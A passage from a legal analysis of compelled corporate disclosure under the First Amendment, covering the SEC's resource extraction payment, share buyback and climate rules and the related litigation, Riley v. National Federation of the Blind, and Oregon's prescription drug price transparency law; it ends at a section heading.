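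The SEC adopted Rule 13q-1 on August 22, 2012, the same day as the conflict minerals rule. The vote was two to one, according to IAS Plus' *SEC issues final rule requiring resource extraction issuers to disclose certain payments*. The rule covered American and foreign companies that filed annual reports with the SEC and explored for, extracted, processed or exported oil, gas or minerals, or acquired a license to do so. The SEC refused to exempt any of these companies, including small and government-owned ones, in its adopting release, *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers* (2012).

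A company had to report taxes, royalties, fees, bonuses, dividends, the government's share of production and payments for infrastructure. It could leave out any payment, or series of related payments, totaling less than $100,000 in the year. For each type of payment, it had to give the total for each project and for each government. The SEC chose not to define "project". Foreign provinces and cities counted as governments, as did companies majority-owned by a foreign government. Payments to the U.S. federal government also counted, but those to American states did not.

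Companies had to file these figures through EDGAR, the SEC's public database, within 150 days of the end of their fiscal year, and tag them electronically so that readers could sort and compare them. The SEC estimated that compliance would cost the industry about $1 billion at first and $200 million to $400 million a year after that.

Some commenters asked the SEC to collect the reports in confidence and publish only a compilation. Their model was the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, a voluntary program that many governments and companies had joined. Under that program, companies and the host government each send their figures confidentially to an independent reconciler, who compares them and publishes a report. The amount of detail in these reports varies by country. The SEC rejected the commenters' proposal because it believed section 1504 did not allow confidential reports.

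### The industry's speech claim

The American Petroleum Institute, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations sued on October 10, 2012, arguing that both the statute and the rule compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. EarthRights, a legal group that represented the charity Oxfam in defending the rule, described the claim as an attack on mandatory disclosure itself. The trade associations objected to publishing the payment figures at all, while the manufacturers who challenged the conflict minerals rule had objected to one phrase. A win on this ground would therefore have threatened many more laws.

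The compelled speech claim was stronger than it may sound, because the usual defense of securities reporting is that it protects investors, and the SEC had written that the social benefit of this rule "differs from the investor protection benefits" it normally seeks. The law was meant mainly to help citizens of other countries, who might never buy the company's shares or its oil, so a challenger could argue that a report written for them was not commercial speech. Even if the report was commercial speech, the government would probably have had to satisfy *Central Hudson*, which Oxfam (2013) cited in its brief, because the D.C. Circuit at that time still reserved the *Zauderer* test for disclosures that prevent deception. At the fourth step of the *Central Hudson* test, the industry could have argued that confidential reports and a public compilation were a less restrictive way to reach the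 same goal.

The government had good answers. A royalty payment is a fact about the company's own business, and disclosing the amount does not commit the company to an opinion about corruption. Investors also wanted the information. The California State Teachers' Retirement System and TIAA-CREF, which manage retirement savings, were among those who supported a rule without exemptions. As with conflict minerals, the SEC could more easily have defended the rule as a way to inform people than proved that it would reduce corruption.

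The trade groups filed their challenge in the D.C. Circuit and, as a precaution, in the federal district court below it. They and the SEC thought the appeals court should hear the case, but Oxfam disagreed. In *American Petroleum Institute, et al v. SEC*, decided in April 2013, the D.C. Circuit agreed with Oxfam that the case was in the wrong court and dismissed the petition without deciding any of the claims.

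### Why the judge vacated the rule

On July 2, 2013, Judge John Bates ruled for the industry in *American Petroleum Institute v. Securities and Exchange Commission* and vacated the rule. He wrote that he would "not reach" the First Amendment challenge because two serious errors by the SEC already required him to vacate it. Federal judges normally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, so his silence does not show what he thought of the First Amendment claim.

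The SEC's first error was to conclude that it had to make every company's report public. It based this on the part of section 1504 that requires it to make each company include its payments in "an annual report". Congress had addressed public access in a separate part, which requires the SEC to put "a compilation of the information" online "to the extent practicable".

Bates disagreed, noting that the word "public" "appears nowhere in this provision". In ordinary English, a report can be confidential, like one an employee gives an employer. A compilation can leave things out, so the SEC could withhold details whose release would harm a company. He also thought the SEC's reading made the words "to the extent practicable" almost pointless, because a compilation would almost always be practicable once every full report was online.

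The SEC replied that the securities laws presume public disclosure, and that it had no use for the reports except to publish them. Bates answered that section 1504, unlike a typical securities provision, had a "global political concern", and that the SEC would need the full reports to decide which details it could practicably release. Oxfam argued that public reports were at least a reasonable choice, even if Congress had not required them. That might have been true, but a court cannot uphold a rule as an exercise of an agency's judgment when the agency believed it had no discretion, as the SEC had.

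For the same reason, Bates did not defer to the SEC's interpretation. At the time, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but only if the agency knew it was choosing among possible readings. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous reporting law means.

The second error concerned countries that forbid companies to disclose their payments. Commenters named Angola, Cameroon, China and Qatar, and warned that companies might have to leave those countries and lose tens of billions of dollars. The SEC assumed, without determining, that the four countries had such laws. It studied three of the 51 issuers operating there and agreed that the rule could cost affected companies billions.

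The SEC still refused an exemption, arguing that one would be inconsistent with section 1504 and might encourage other governments to pass secrecy laws. Bates rejected the first reason because every exemption is inconsistent with the requirement it relaxes, and Congress had given the SEC power to grant exemptions from this part of the securities laws. He took the second more seriously. The Environmental Law Reporter's *American Petroleum Institute v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (2013) notes that he conceded a broad exemption could gut the law, since any country could escape it by banning disclosure. But the SEC had not properly considered a narrower exemption, such as one limited to existing bans, which would have given other governments no reason to pass new ones. With so much money at stake, Bates held that the refusal was "arbitrary and capricious", the standard federal courts use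 to strike down poorly reasoned agency decisions.

Neither holding prevented the SEC from adopting much the same rule again if it gave better reasons. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2013), Bates wrote only that the SEC "may well strike a different balance" now that it knew it had more authority than it had thought.

### Reporting to an agency and publishing to the world

Bates was interpreting one statute, but his distinction between reporting and publication also matters under the First Amendment. He cited *Full Value Advisors v. SEC*, a 2011 case about the requirement that investment managers report their holdings to the SEC. The D.C. Circuit upheld that requirement but declined to decide whether the SEC could constitutionally publish the information, because the agency might never do so.

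In letters to Bates after the hearing, lawyers for the two sides disagreed about what the reporting system for investment managers showed. Shirey (2013), for the SEC, called it consistent with a "presumption of public disclosure". Scalia (2013), for the trade groups, replied that it proved that not all reports to the SEC are public. Both had a point, because the statute requires the SEC to publish most of what investment managers report, but it makes exceptions and imposes the publication duty in wording separate from the reporting requirement.

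A compelled speech objection is weaker when a company reports only to a regulator. Agencies could not collect taxes or inspect factories without requiring information, and a company that answers a regulator's questions has not had to address the public. If the agency then publishes totals under its own name, the government is the speaker. The company may still bring a separate legal claim that the agency has exposed its trade secrets.

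Confidential reporting is less useful to everyone else, however. An Angolan citizen could not have used a report that only the SEC could see, and a compilation that combined several companies' payments might have hidden the one she wanted to check. Legislators who want company-by-company figures to be public therefore need to write that into the law. If they leave the choice to an agency, challengers can also argue under *Central Hudson* that a milder alternative was available. The conflict minerals judges pointed to such an alternative when they suggested that the government publish its own list.

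### Congress cancels the second version

Congress's original deadline for the rule was April 2011, and the SEC was slow to replace the vacated version. Oxfam sued again, in Massachusetts, and won an order in September 2015 that forced the agency to act. The SEC proposed a new version that December and promised to vote on a final rule by June 27, 2016. It adopted the rule on that day without a public meeting, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Declines to Define Mineral Resource Extraction Rule Then Defines It Anyway* (2016).

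The SEC's *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers* (2016) again required public, company-by-company reports, this time as the agency's own choice. It defined a project by the contract, license or lease under which the company owed the payments, so readers could usually trace a payment to a particular agreement.

No court ruled on this version. Congress canceled it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule if both houses pass a resolution and the president signs it. The SEC's *Specialized Disclosures; Resource Extraction Issuers* dates the resolution to February 14, 2017. After such a resolution, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorizes it.

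The resolution canceled the rule but not section 1504, so the SEC still had to issue a rule. The Congressional Review Act barred it from reissuing the canceled rule in "substantially the same" form but does not define that phrase, so the agency had to guess how different the next version needed to be.

Both defeats involved matters that Congress had left to the SEC. Bates faulted the agency's choices on publication and exemptions, and the 2017 resolution could overturn only an agency's rule. A legislature that puts the main terms of a disclosure mandate in the statute avoids much of this risk, although a later legislature can repeal the statute.

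### What the 2020 version reveals

The SEC adopted a third version in December 2020. Reports are still public and still name the company, but the rule now defines a project by the resource, the extraction method, and the state, province or similar region where the work is done. Two drilling licenses in one province can therefore count as a single project.

Suppose an oil company has two licenses to drill onshore wells in the same province. In one year it pays the national government a $40 million signing bonus and $10 million in royalties for license A, and a $2 million bonus and $5 million in royalties for license B. Under the 2012 rule, the company would have had to decide for itself what counted as a project, but it would most naturally have treated each license as a separate project.

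| What readers would see | 2012 version, one project per license | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Signing bonuses | $40 million for A, $2 million for B | $42 million for oil wells in the province |
| Royalties | $10 million for A, $5 million for B | $15 million for oil wells in the province |
| Total paid to the national government | $57 million | $57 million |
| If the country's law forbids disclosure | The same figures | Possibly no figures, only a notice that the company is using an exemption |

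A local journalist with the first set of figures could ask why license B sold for a twentieth of the price of license A. There might be an innocent reason, such as a smaller oil field, but with the second set she would not know to ask. A definition that looks technical can therefore remove the most revealing part of a spending report while leaving the total unchanged.

The exemptions go beyond the one that Bates faulted the SEC for refusing. Skadden's *New Resource Extraction Payment Disclosures Due September 26, 2024* (2024) explains that a company that meets certain conditions may withhold payment information if a foreign law or an existing contract forbids disclosure. The company does not need the SEC's advance approval, but it must still submit the form and disclose that it is relying on the exemption. Smaller companies are also exempt unless another country's reporting system covers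 them. Companies that report under the rules of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway or Canada can use those reports instead, according to Carter Ledyard.

Companies also face less liability for mistakes because they now "furnish" the reports to the SEC rather than "file" them. Both kinds of report are public, but a furnished report does not expose the company to a claim under the section of the securities laws that covers false statements in filings, as Covington's *First Resource Extraction Payment Disclosures Due by September 26, 2024* (2024) notes. The general ban on fraud still applies.

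Companies whose fiscal year matches the calendar year had to submit their first reports by September 26, 2024, more than fourteen years after Congress passed section 1504. The requirement was still in the federal regulations in February 2026, and the reports for 2025 were due on September 28, 2026, according to Gibson Dunn.

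## Share buybacks and climate risk: speech claims against later SEC rules

In the payments case, Judge Bates did not decide the First Amendment question because he could vacate the rule without doing so. Ten years later, in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), Judge Jerry Smith considered a rule that required issuers to explain why they were buying back their own shares. Writing for a unanimous panel, he first held that the government may compel that kind of explanation, then found other faults with the rule. Trade groups and Republican state attorneys general soon brought broader speech claims against the SEC's 2024 rule on climate risk, but no court has ruled on them.

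### What the buyback rule required

When a company buys back its own shares, it spreads its profit over fewer of them. Suppose a retailer earns $100 million in a year and has 50 million shares, so it earns $2.00 per share. If it buys back 5 million shares, the same profit comes to $2.22 per share. If the chief executive gets a bonus once earnings reach $2.20 per share, an outside investor can't easily tell whether the directors bought the shares to trigger the bonus or because they thought the market had priced the shares too low, which would be good news for investors.

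The SEC thought companies knew things about their buybacks that investors needed and could not find out themselves, a problem known as information asymmetry. In May 2023 it adopted a rule that mainly required companies to state their reasons for buying back shares and to file a quarterly record of the shares they bought each day. An earlier draft would have given them one business day to report each purchase. The SEC did not claim that most buybacks were abusive, and its own study had found that they can be an efficient use of capital.

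The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two Texas business groups sued nine days later in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. They objected to the whole rule as bad rulemaking, but their First Amendment claim covered only the requirement to give reasons, not the daily figures. This suggests their lawyers thought a speech claim against numbers would be weaker.

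### Why the Zauderer test applied

The business groups argued that a company's reason for a decision is a subjective opinion, so it cannot be "purely factual". Smith thought an earlier Fifth Circuit case, *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2022), had already settled the point. The court had upheld a Texas law that required large social media platforms to tell users why their posts were removed. Smith took this to mean that when a company must "explain the reason" for its actions, the disclosure is purely factual.

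He relied on precedent and said little about why this should be so. One justification is that a company's reason is a fact about the company, even when the reason is an opinion. "We thought our shares were cheap" can be a true or false account of what the directors thought, whether or not the shares were cheap. This justification is harder to apply to a whole board, because its members may vote for the same buyback for different reasons.

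The groups also said that buybacks were among the most controversial decisions a company can make. Smith answered that it was hard to think of a more controversial topic than content moderation, yet the court in *NetChoice* had treated the platforms' explanations as uncontroversial. He read the Supreme Court's decision in *NIFLA* narrowly, as holding only that abortion is too controversial for the lenient test. That reading is very useful to anyone defending a disclosure mandate, since few subjects of corporate reports are as divisive as abortion. But other courts don't have to accept it, because Justice Thomas's opinion did not say that abortion was the only such topic.

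The SEC then had to satisfy the Zauderer test, and Smith found that it did. He accepted "promoting the free flow of commercial information" as a legitimate interest. That interest is close to the general wish to inform consumers that Judge Kavanaugh had called insufficient in the meat labeling case. But the SEC also had evidence that companies buy back shares for different reasons, some bad for investors. Smith wrote that the harm only had to be more than hypothetical, and that "we need not be persuaded by the SEC's reasoning" to find that it was. As for the burden, companies could write the explanation in their own words and had to include it only in SEC filings. He contrasted this with the government-written notice in *NIFLA*.

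The ruling has two weak points. First, both sides agreed that the rule compelled disclosures only where issuers engage in commercial speech, so Smith had no reason to decide the question. Second, Smith applied the lenient test to a securities filing without discussing the D.C. Circuit's refusal, in the conflict minerals case, to apply it outside advertising and product labels. A challenger in another court could still raise that limit.

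Second, when Smith wrote the buyback opinion, the Supreme Court had already agreed to review *NetChoice*. He said the decision bound his court until the justices ruled otherwise. In July 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, they vacated it because the lower court had not properly analyzed a facial challenge. They did not decide whether Texas could require the explanations, though they cited *Zauderer* for the test that such requirements must meet. The buyback opinion remains, but most of its reasoning came from a decision that no longer has legal force.

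### Why the court vacated the rule anyway

The rule failed under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make rules. The SEC had said that it could not put numbers on many of the rule's effects and had asked the public for data that would help. The business groups suggested three ways to do it:

- use academic databases on executive pay to see how often bonuses depend on earnings per share;
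- repeat a British study that had estimated how many companies used buybacks to trigger bonuses;
- look at how investors responded in countries that required more frequent reports.

The SEC admitted that it had considered none of these. Smith agreed with the agency that it did not always have to quantify costs and benefits. But he thought it could not ask for data, ignore what it received and still say that quantification was impossible.

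Smith also held that the SEC had not shown that badly motivated buybacks were a genuine problem. The agency argued that the mere possibility of such buybacks left investors uncertain, and that this was enough. Smith replied that people reasonably worry less about things that are rare or trivial, so the SEC needed some idea of how common and how serious these buybacks were. He also found that the SEC had contradicted itself by writing in one place that companies kept buyback details private because competitors could use them, and in another that publishing the details would cost most companies little.

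Smith called even the explanation requirement, which had survived the speech claim, "clear as mud." The SEC had told issuers to avoid boilerplate but gave them only a loose list of suggested topics, with no assurance that covering them all would be enough.

The panel gave the SEC 30 days to correct these defects. On November 22 the agency asked the court for more time and, according to Covington's *Court Vacates SEC's Share Repurchase Disclosure Rule* (2023), suspended the rule indefinitely. The court refused the request. Smith vacated the rule on December 19, 2023, after the SEC conceded that it could not meet the deadline.

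The panel's speech ruling is harder to dismiss as a passing remark because the SEC had a chance to repair the rule. Better estimates might have kept the rule in force, but they could not have cured a First Amendment violation, so the panel had good reason to decide the speech claim.

Smith thus found that the same evidence satisfied the First Amendment but not rulemaking law. A legislature does not have to satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act, so the explanation requirement would probably have survived this lawsuit if Congress had written it into a statute.

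### What the 2024 climate rule required

The SEC adopted its climate rule on March 6, 2024, by three votes to two, less than three months after a court vacated its buyback rule. The agency later turned against the climate rule, and its *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) summarizes the requirements. Many of them applied only to material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would consider important in buying or selling securities.

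| What a company would have reported | When it had to report |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases from its own operations and from generating the electricity it bought | Only larger companies, and only if the emissions were material |
| Climate risks, including their effects on strategy and finances | If the risks had affected the company materially or were reasonably likely to |
| How it managed those risks | If the risks were material |
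| The board's oversight of climate risks | Whether or not the risks were material |
| Climate targets | If they had affected the business materially or were reasonably likely to |
| A note to the financial statements on climate-related expenditure | Partly above fixed thresholds, partly if material |

Larger companies would also have needed an outside firm to check their emissions figures. Nearly every issuer would have had to start complying by its 2027 fiscal year.

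Challengers sued in six appeals courts, and a judicial panel sent all the suits to the Eighth Circuit as *Iowa v. SEC*. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2026), states and industry groups argued that the SEC lacked authority for the rule, had adopted it improperly and had violated the First Amendment, while environmental groups challenged the rule as too weak. The transfer may have helped the speech claim. Several challengers, including the Chamber of Commerce, had sued in the Fifth Circuit, where Smith's four-month-old ruling would have been binding precedent against them, but the Eighth Circuit was free to disagree with it.

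### Climate change as a controversial subject

The challengers' most direct speech argument built on *NIFLA*. They could say that if a notice about abortion is too controversial for the lenient test, a report about climate change is too. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative nonprofit, objected in its *Petitioners' Opening Brief* (2024) that the rule made companies disclose "controversial climate change views".

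A group of law and finance professors went further in a 2024 brief to the Eighth Circuit. To argue that the required information was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, they cited books such as Bjorn Lomborg's *False Alarm* and Steven Koonin's *Unsettled*, which dispute common views about the dangers of climate change or the certainty of the science. They asked for strict scrutiny because they believed the rule "regulates ideological expression and engages in viewpoint discrimination". That part of the brief cites a Democratic Party document and a White House press briefing, apparently as evidence of a political aim.

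The SEC answered that it was asking companies for factual information about the risks to their own businesses, not for their views, according to Mondaq's *SEC Climate Rulemaking Litigation Heats Up as SEC, States and Interest Groups*. An oil refiner can report how many tons of carbon dioxide it emits, or what a hurricane cost it, without saying anything about how fast the planet is warming or who should pay for it.

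The SEC's best reply to the professors was that the climate rule, unlike the clinics' notice in *NIFLA*, concerned each company's own business. That reply would probably have been enough under Smith's reading of *NIFLA*, but a court that read the case more broadly could have sided with the professors.

The word "controversy" can also mislead. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) said that the rules had "generated national controversy". He was describing a dispute over whether companies should have to report, and almost any expensive mandate can cause one. If such a dispute were enough to rule out the lenient test, companies could avoid the test by objecting strongly to a mandate.

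### Forecasts about risk and strategy

The rule's narrative requirements are harder to defend as "purely factual". A company had to describe risks that were reasonably likely to affect it materially, including "transition risks". These are the costs of a shift away from fossil fuels, such as new taxes or the loss of customers to cleaner products. The National Legal and Policy Center called such risks "speculative". An oil refiner, for example, would have to make a prediction about politics to judge whether a carbon tax was reasonably likely to hurt its business.

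The buyback ruling helps less with disclosures that require a company to predict what Congress will do about carbon. A company knows better than anyone else why it decided to buy back its shares, but it has no such advantage in predicting legislation.

But public companies already write this kind of forecast. Their annual reports describe material risks to the business, which often depend on politics, such as tariffs or limits on drug prices. In a comment on the 2022 proposal, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, called such disclosures "an integral part of the regulation of securities". It doubted that they raised a First Amendment question and thought they would easily pass the lenient test if they did. The institute later filed a brief supporting the SEC for 17 First Amendment scholars (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Iowa v. Securities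 Exchange Commission*, 2024). The consumer group Public Citizen also filed a brief, which argued that the disclosures met the standard for commercial speech. However, *Can We Talk Climate?* (Choi and Barsa, 2023) described the law on compelled commercial speech as unsettled.

The rule's design also weakened the objection, because each company decided whether a risk was material and described it in its own words. A company that honestly concluded that climate policy posed no material risk did not have to report one. In the conflict minerals rule, by contrast, the government wrote the disputed phrase.

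### Information beyond what investors need

The belief that securities reporting is safe from free speech claims rests largely on a remark in *Ohralik* about exchanging information about securities. A challenger can argue that this remark protects only rules that give investors financially important information. On this view, a company that must report other things is addressing campaigners or voters rather than investors, and its report may not be commercial speech. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petitioners' Joint Opening Brief*, the business groups argued that parts of the climate rule had no counterpart in existing securities disclosure. If so, the SEC could not defend those parts by appealing to tradition.

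The SEC had tried to prevent this objection. After companies complained about the first draft, it limited many of the requirements to material information and dropped the requirement to report emissions from suppliers and customers. It cited these changes in its brief. But it kept some requirements that did not depend on materiality, such as describing the board's oversight. These were the easiest to attack on this ground, although they called for fairly plain facts about the company.

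The SEC also described the climate rule's purpose more carefully than it had described the purposes of its conflict minerals and payments rules in 2012. It had said then that the benefits of those rules were distinct from investor protection. The SEC (2024) presented the climate rule as a response to investors' demand for "consistent, comparable, and reliable information" about the financial effects of climate risks. As with the meat labels, that aim needed little proof, and the SEC did not have to show that the rule would reduce emissions.

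The SEC's later statements would make that defense harder to repeat. In 2026 it wrote that it should not require information "desired by some political interests for the purpose of influencing business practices". If a future commission adopts a similar rule, opponents can quote this passage against the rule.

The professors argued that the rule would also fail intermediate scrutiny. In that part of their brief, they cited the SEC's 2010 guidance on how existing reporting duties applied to climate change, presumably to show that a milder measure already existed. The SEC could have answered that general duties had not given investors figures they could compare across companies, which was its main stated reason for the new rule.

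### How the case stopped short of a ruling

The SEC suspended the rule on April 4, 2024, until the courts finished reviewing it. The two sides completed their written arguments that fall, but the court never held a hearing, according to the State of Iowa's *Motion to Lift Abeyance* (2026). By then, a presidential election was about to change the SEC's leadership.

Mark Uyeda, the commissioner who had cited the conflict minerals rule in arguing against the climate rule, became acting chairman in January 2025. On February 11 he announced that he was "taking action" on the climate rule, in a statement that the SEC (2025) sent to the court. On March 27 the commission voted to stop defending the rule. Its lawyers stopped making the arguments in their brief, including those on speech. A group of states that had joined the case to support the rule continued to defend it.

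The court paused the case in April and asked the SEC what it planned to do. On July 23, the agency answered that it "does not intend to review or reconsider the Rules" and wanted the court to decide the case, according to DLA Piper's *SEC asks Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals to rule on Climate Rules* (2025). A ruling against the rules would have spared the SEC from having to repeal them, and might have limited what a later commission could adopt.

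The Eighth Circuit declined and, on September 12, 2025, put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered its climate disclosure rule through the normal public process or defended it again. The judges wrote that deciding the rule's fate was "the agency's responsibility", according to Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Orders SEC to Either Defend Climate Disclosure Regulation or Write*.

The challengers tried to restart the case on May 8, 2026. They asked the court to accept what they called the SEC's concession that the rule was unlawful, and either vacate the rule or schedule a hearing. The states defending the rule replied that the court did not have to act on the "SEC's say-so", and that the challengers lost nothing by waiting while the rule was suspended. The court denied the motion on May 21, as the Climate Litigation Database's *Iowa v. Securities & Exchange Commission* records.

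About a week later, the SEC proposed to rescind the entire rule. It now called the rule a "dramatic overreach" of its authority and said the costs outweighed the benefits to investors. It did not list the First Amendment among its grounds, although it adopted many of the challengers' other arguments. The public had until August 3 to comment, and Holland & Knight (2026) expected a final vote later in the year.

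If the SEC completes the repeal, the Eighth Circuit will probably dismiss the case as moot, since there will be no rule left to judge. No judge in that case will then have ruled on either side's speech arguments. Business groups have raised similar arguments against California's climate laws, which a change of leadership at the SEC does not affect.

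## Laws that required spending figures: charity fundraisers and Oregon drug makers

No judge decided the oil and mining companies' question of whether the government can make a company publish sums of money. Courts have ruled on similar requirements in two other industries, with opposite results. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made fundraisers tell donors how much of their past collections had reached charity. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an Oregon law that makes drug makers report their costs, including what they spend on safety research. Both laws required figures that a company could work out from its own books. The outcomes differ mostly because of where the company had to state the figures and what else it was saying at the time.

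### A percentage before every appeal for money

Charities often hire professional fundraisers, who keep part of what they collect. A study found that North Carolina's largest fundraisers had kept well over half of what they raised during the previous five years, so the state tightened its law in 1985. The new law limited fundraisers' fees and made them wait for a license before starting work. It also required them to tell each donor, before asking for money, the average share of gross receipts they had passed on to charities in the state over the past 12 months.

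Fundraisers, charities and donors sued together and won on all three points at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina, Inc.* (1988). Seven of the nine justices rejected the disclosure requirement. Justice Brennan, who had objected to the lenient test in *Zauderer* three years earlier, wrote the opinion.

North Carolina argued that the figure was commercial speech because it concerned only the fundraiser's profit. Brennan doubted this, but wrote that even if it were true, the figure lost its commercial character when it was "inextricably intertwined" with an appeal for charity. Earlier cases had given such appeals full protection because people who ask for money for a cause usually argue for it too. Brennan thought it would be artificial to apply different tests to different phrases of the same conversation.

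The state also argued that compelling a fact burdens a speaker less than compelling an opinion. Brennan answered with the example of a law requiring anyone who campaigned for a public project to begin every speech with the average cost overrun on similar projects. The number might be accurate and useful to the audience, but the law would still interfere with the speech. Requiring a speaker to state an accurate number can therefore violate the First Amendment when the speech is fully protected. Brennan added in a footnote that purely commercial speech is "more susceptible to compelled disclosure requirements", and cited *Zauderer*.

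The requirement easily failed the strictest test. Donors already knew that fundraising costs money, and another state law entitled them to the percentage if they asked. The rule would have hurt small or unpopular charities most, because they depend most on professional fundraisers and have the highest costs. A fundraiser who disclosed a bad figure would seldom get to explain it, because the disclosure would be "the last words spoken as the donor closes the door".

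The Court also thought the figure was badly designed. Suppose a fundraiser ran a dinner dance that raised $100,000 and sent $30,000 of it to the charity, then a door-to-door drive that raised the same amount and sent $70,000. In its next door-to-door drive, it would have to tell potential donors that charities had received 50 percent, even though its previous door-to-door drive had sent 70 percent. The figure also combined the fundraiser's fee with costs such as printing, which a charity using volunteers would also have to pay but would not have to disclose.

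Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. He compared the rule to the disclosures that accompany a sale of securities, since it required only "relevant and verifiable facts" in a transaction that was at least partly commercial. But he agreed that past percentages were a very rough guide to the current drive, and said the state's case would have been stronger if it had shown that a fundraiser's percentage stayed about the same from drive to drive.

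### Letting the state publish the filings

Brennan suggested a milder way to inform donors. North Carolina already made fundraisers file detailed financial forms, and "as a general rule, the State may itself publish" them. Donors could then look up the numbers without fundraisers having to recite them when asking for money. Elsewhere in the opinion, he wrote that the state "may constitutionally require fundraisers to disclose certain financial information to the State".

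These remarks help anyone defending a spending report, but nobody in *Riley* had challenged the filing requirement, so the Court did not have to test it. Brennan also did not say how much detail a state could demand or publish. He was comparing two ways of giving donors the same information, and he objected to North Carolina's way because it interrupted a conversation, which a yearly filing does not do.

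### What Oregon's HB 4005 requires

Thirty years later, Oregon chose the method Brennan had recommended. Its Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act of 2018 (HB 4005) requires drug makers to send reports to the state's Department of Consumer and Business Services, which posts most of their contents online.

The part of the law that reached the courts covers a drug that meets two conditions. Its price was at least $100 for a month's supply, or for a course of treatment shorter than a month, and the price rose by 10 percent or more over the previous calendar year. "Price" means the national list price to wholesalers, not what a patient pays at the pharmacy. A drug that went from $200 to $225 a month would therefore need a report, while one that went from $200 to $215 would not. For each drug that qualifies, the company must report:

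- the drug's name, its price and the percentage increase over the year;
- how long the drug has been on the market;
- the factors that contributed to the price increase;
- the name of any generic version;
- research and development costs that were paid with public funds;
- the direct costs of manufacturing, marketing and distributing the drug, and of "ongoing safety and effectiveness research" on it;
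- the year's sales revenue and profit from the drug;
- its introductory price and its yearly increases over the past five years;
- the ten highest prices that buyers in other countries paid for it during the year;
- anything else the company considers relevant to the increase;
- documents that support all of this.

The law requires the company to report only the publicly funded part of what it spent to invent the drug. But the company must also report its continuing spending on safety research as a separate figure for each drug, which makes the law the closest existing parallel to one on AI safety budgets.

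The department first read the duty to report "factors" broadly, and its regulation called for a narrative explaining all the major financial and nonfinancial reasons for the increase and its size. During the appeal, the department changed the regulation to ask for this narrative "voluntarily", but the statute still requires drug makers to report the factors.

### A narrow argument and a broad judgment

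The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's trade association, brought a facial challenge in December 2019. It claimed that the reports were compelled speech and that publishing trade secrets from them would take its members' property without compensation. Two other claims were not part of the appeal.

When PhRMA asked the trial judge to rule in its favor without a trial, it directed its speech argument only at the duty to explain price increases. It made no separate argument against reporting manufacturing costs, safety research or profits, but Judge Michael Mosman declared the entire list unconstitutional in February 2024. Oregon objected that he should strike down only the part PhRMA had challenged. Mosman replied that the state had raised severability too late.

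He agreed with Oregon that the reports were commercial speech, but he refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because the law made companies speak on a controversial topic and justify their side of it. He applied *Central Hudson* instead and found that Oregon had no data showing that the law would "actually reduce the cost of prescription drugs". The conflict minerals phrase had failed for a similar lack of proof.

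The Ninth Circuit reversed the district judge on August 26, 2025, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. Judge Lucy Koh wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Jennifer Sung. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the speech claim but agreed with them on trade secrets.

### Why the majority called the reports commercial speech

Koh first considered whether courts should treat a report to the government the same way as a statement that a company must make directly to the public. PhRMA wanted strict scrutiny for every required report unless its contents were commercial speech. Oregon wanted strict scrutiny only for reports that force a company to make a political or ideological statement. Koh preferred Oregon's approach. She pointed out that businesses and charities file large numbers of reports on taxes, chemicals, faulty medical devices and executive pay, and that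 governments publish many of them.

One of her best arguments came from *Riley*. A fundraiser's filing with the state is not an advertisement, offers nothing for sale, and exists only because the law requires it. Under PhRMA's approach, combined with a narrow definition of commercial speech, the filings that Brennan had recommended would face strict scrutiny. Bea replied that the share a fundraiser keeps is the price of its services, and a price is commercial speech wherever it appears. That explains the percentage well enough, but it is less convincing for the "detailed financial disclosure forms" that Brennan said a state could publish, which presumably contained more than a price.

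However, Koh did not adopt Oregon's approach. Two recent Ninth Circuit decisions about technology companies' reports might have prevented her from doing so, and she thought Oregon won under either approach. Bea called her discussion dicta, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to decide the case.

Her ruling therefore depends on the reports being commercial speech. They don't fit the usual definitions well, because a report to a state agency is not an advertisement and doesn't propose a sale. But the Ninth Circuit had also treated speech as commercial when it "communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction", and Koh read this to include information about the transaction beyond its terms. The reports covered particular drugs that people could buy, and the legislature had said it wanted to help public and private buyers negotiate discounts. The reports also meant little apart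 from those sales. Koh gave the example of a drug maker's distribution costs, which nobody would discuss except in connection with selling the drug.

That example matters because it is one of the few places where she addressed spending directly. Otherwise she said only that the costs, the profits and the reasons for an increase were "no less tethered to commercial transactions" than the prices. A buyer might dispute this for some of them, because the price of a drug is a term of the sale, while the cost of making it is something the seller would usually rather keep from the buyer. Koh answered that governments often require companies to reveal things they would not volunteer, such as the health risks of cigarettes, and that courts still treat those statements as commercial.

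PhRMA argued that the law also compelled opinions about why drug prices are high. Koh disagreed, because a company would only be reporting the historical fact of what it had considered when it set a price. Oregon's lawyer had told the judges that a short list would be enough, such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". Companies could also add anything they wanted, including a statement that someone else was to blame. In the buyback case, Judge Smith had likewise treated a company's reasons as facts about the company.

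It also did not matter to Koh that drug prices are a political issue, because under *Central Hudson* speech can remain commercial even when its subject is under public debate. She noted that how much a disclosure reveals about a company's internal strategies might matter at a later step, in deciding whether it is "purely factual" enough for *Zauderer*. But she did not have to decide that question, because she found that the law passed the harder intermediate test.

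### How the law passed intermediate scrutiny

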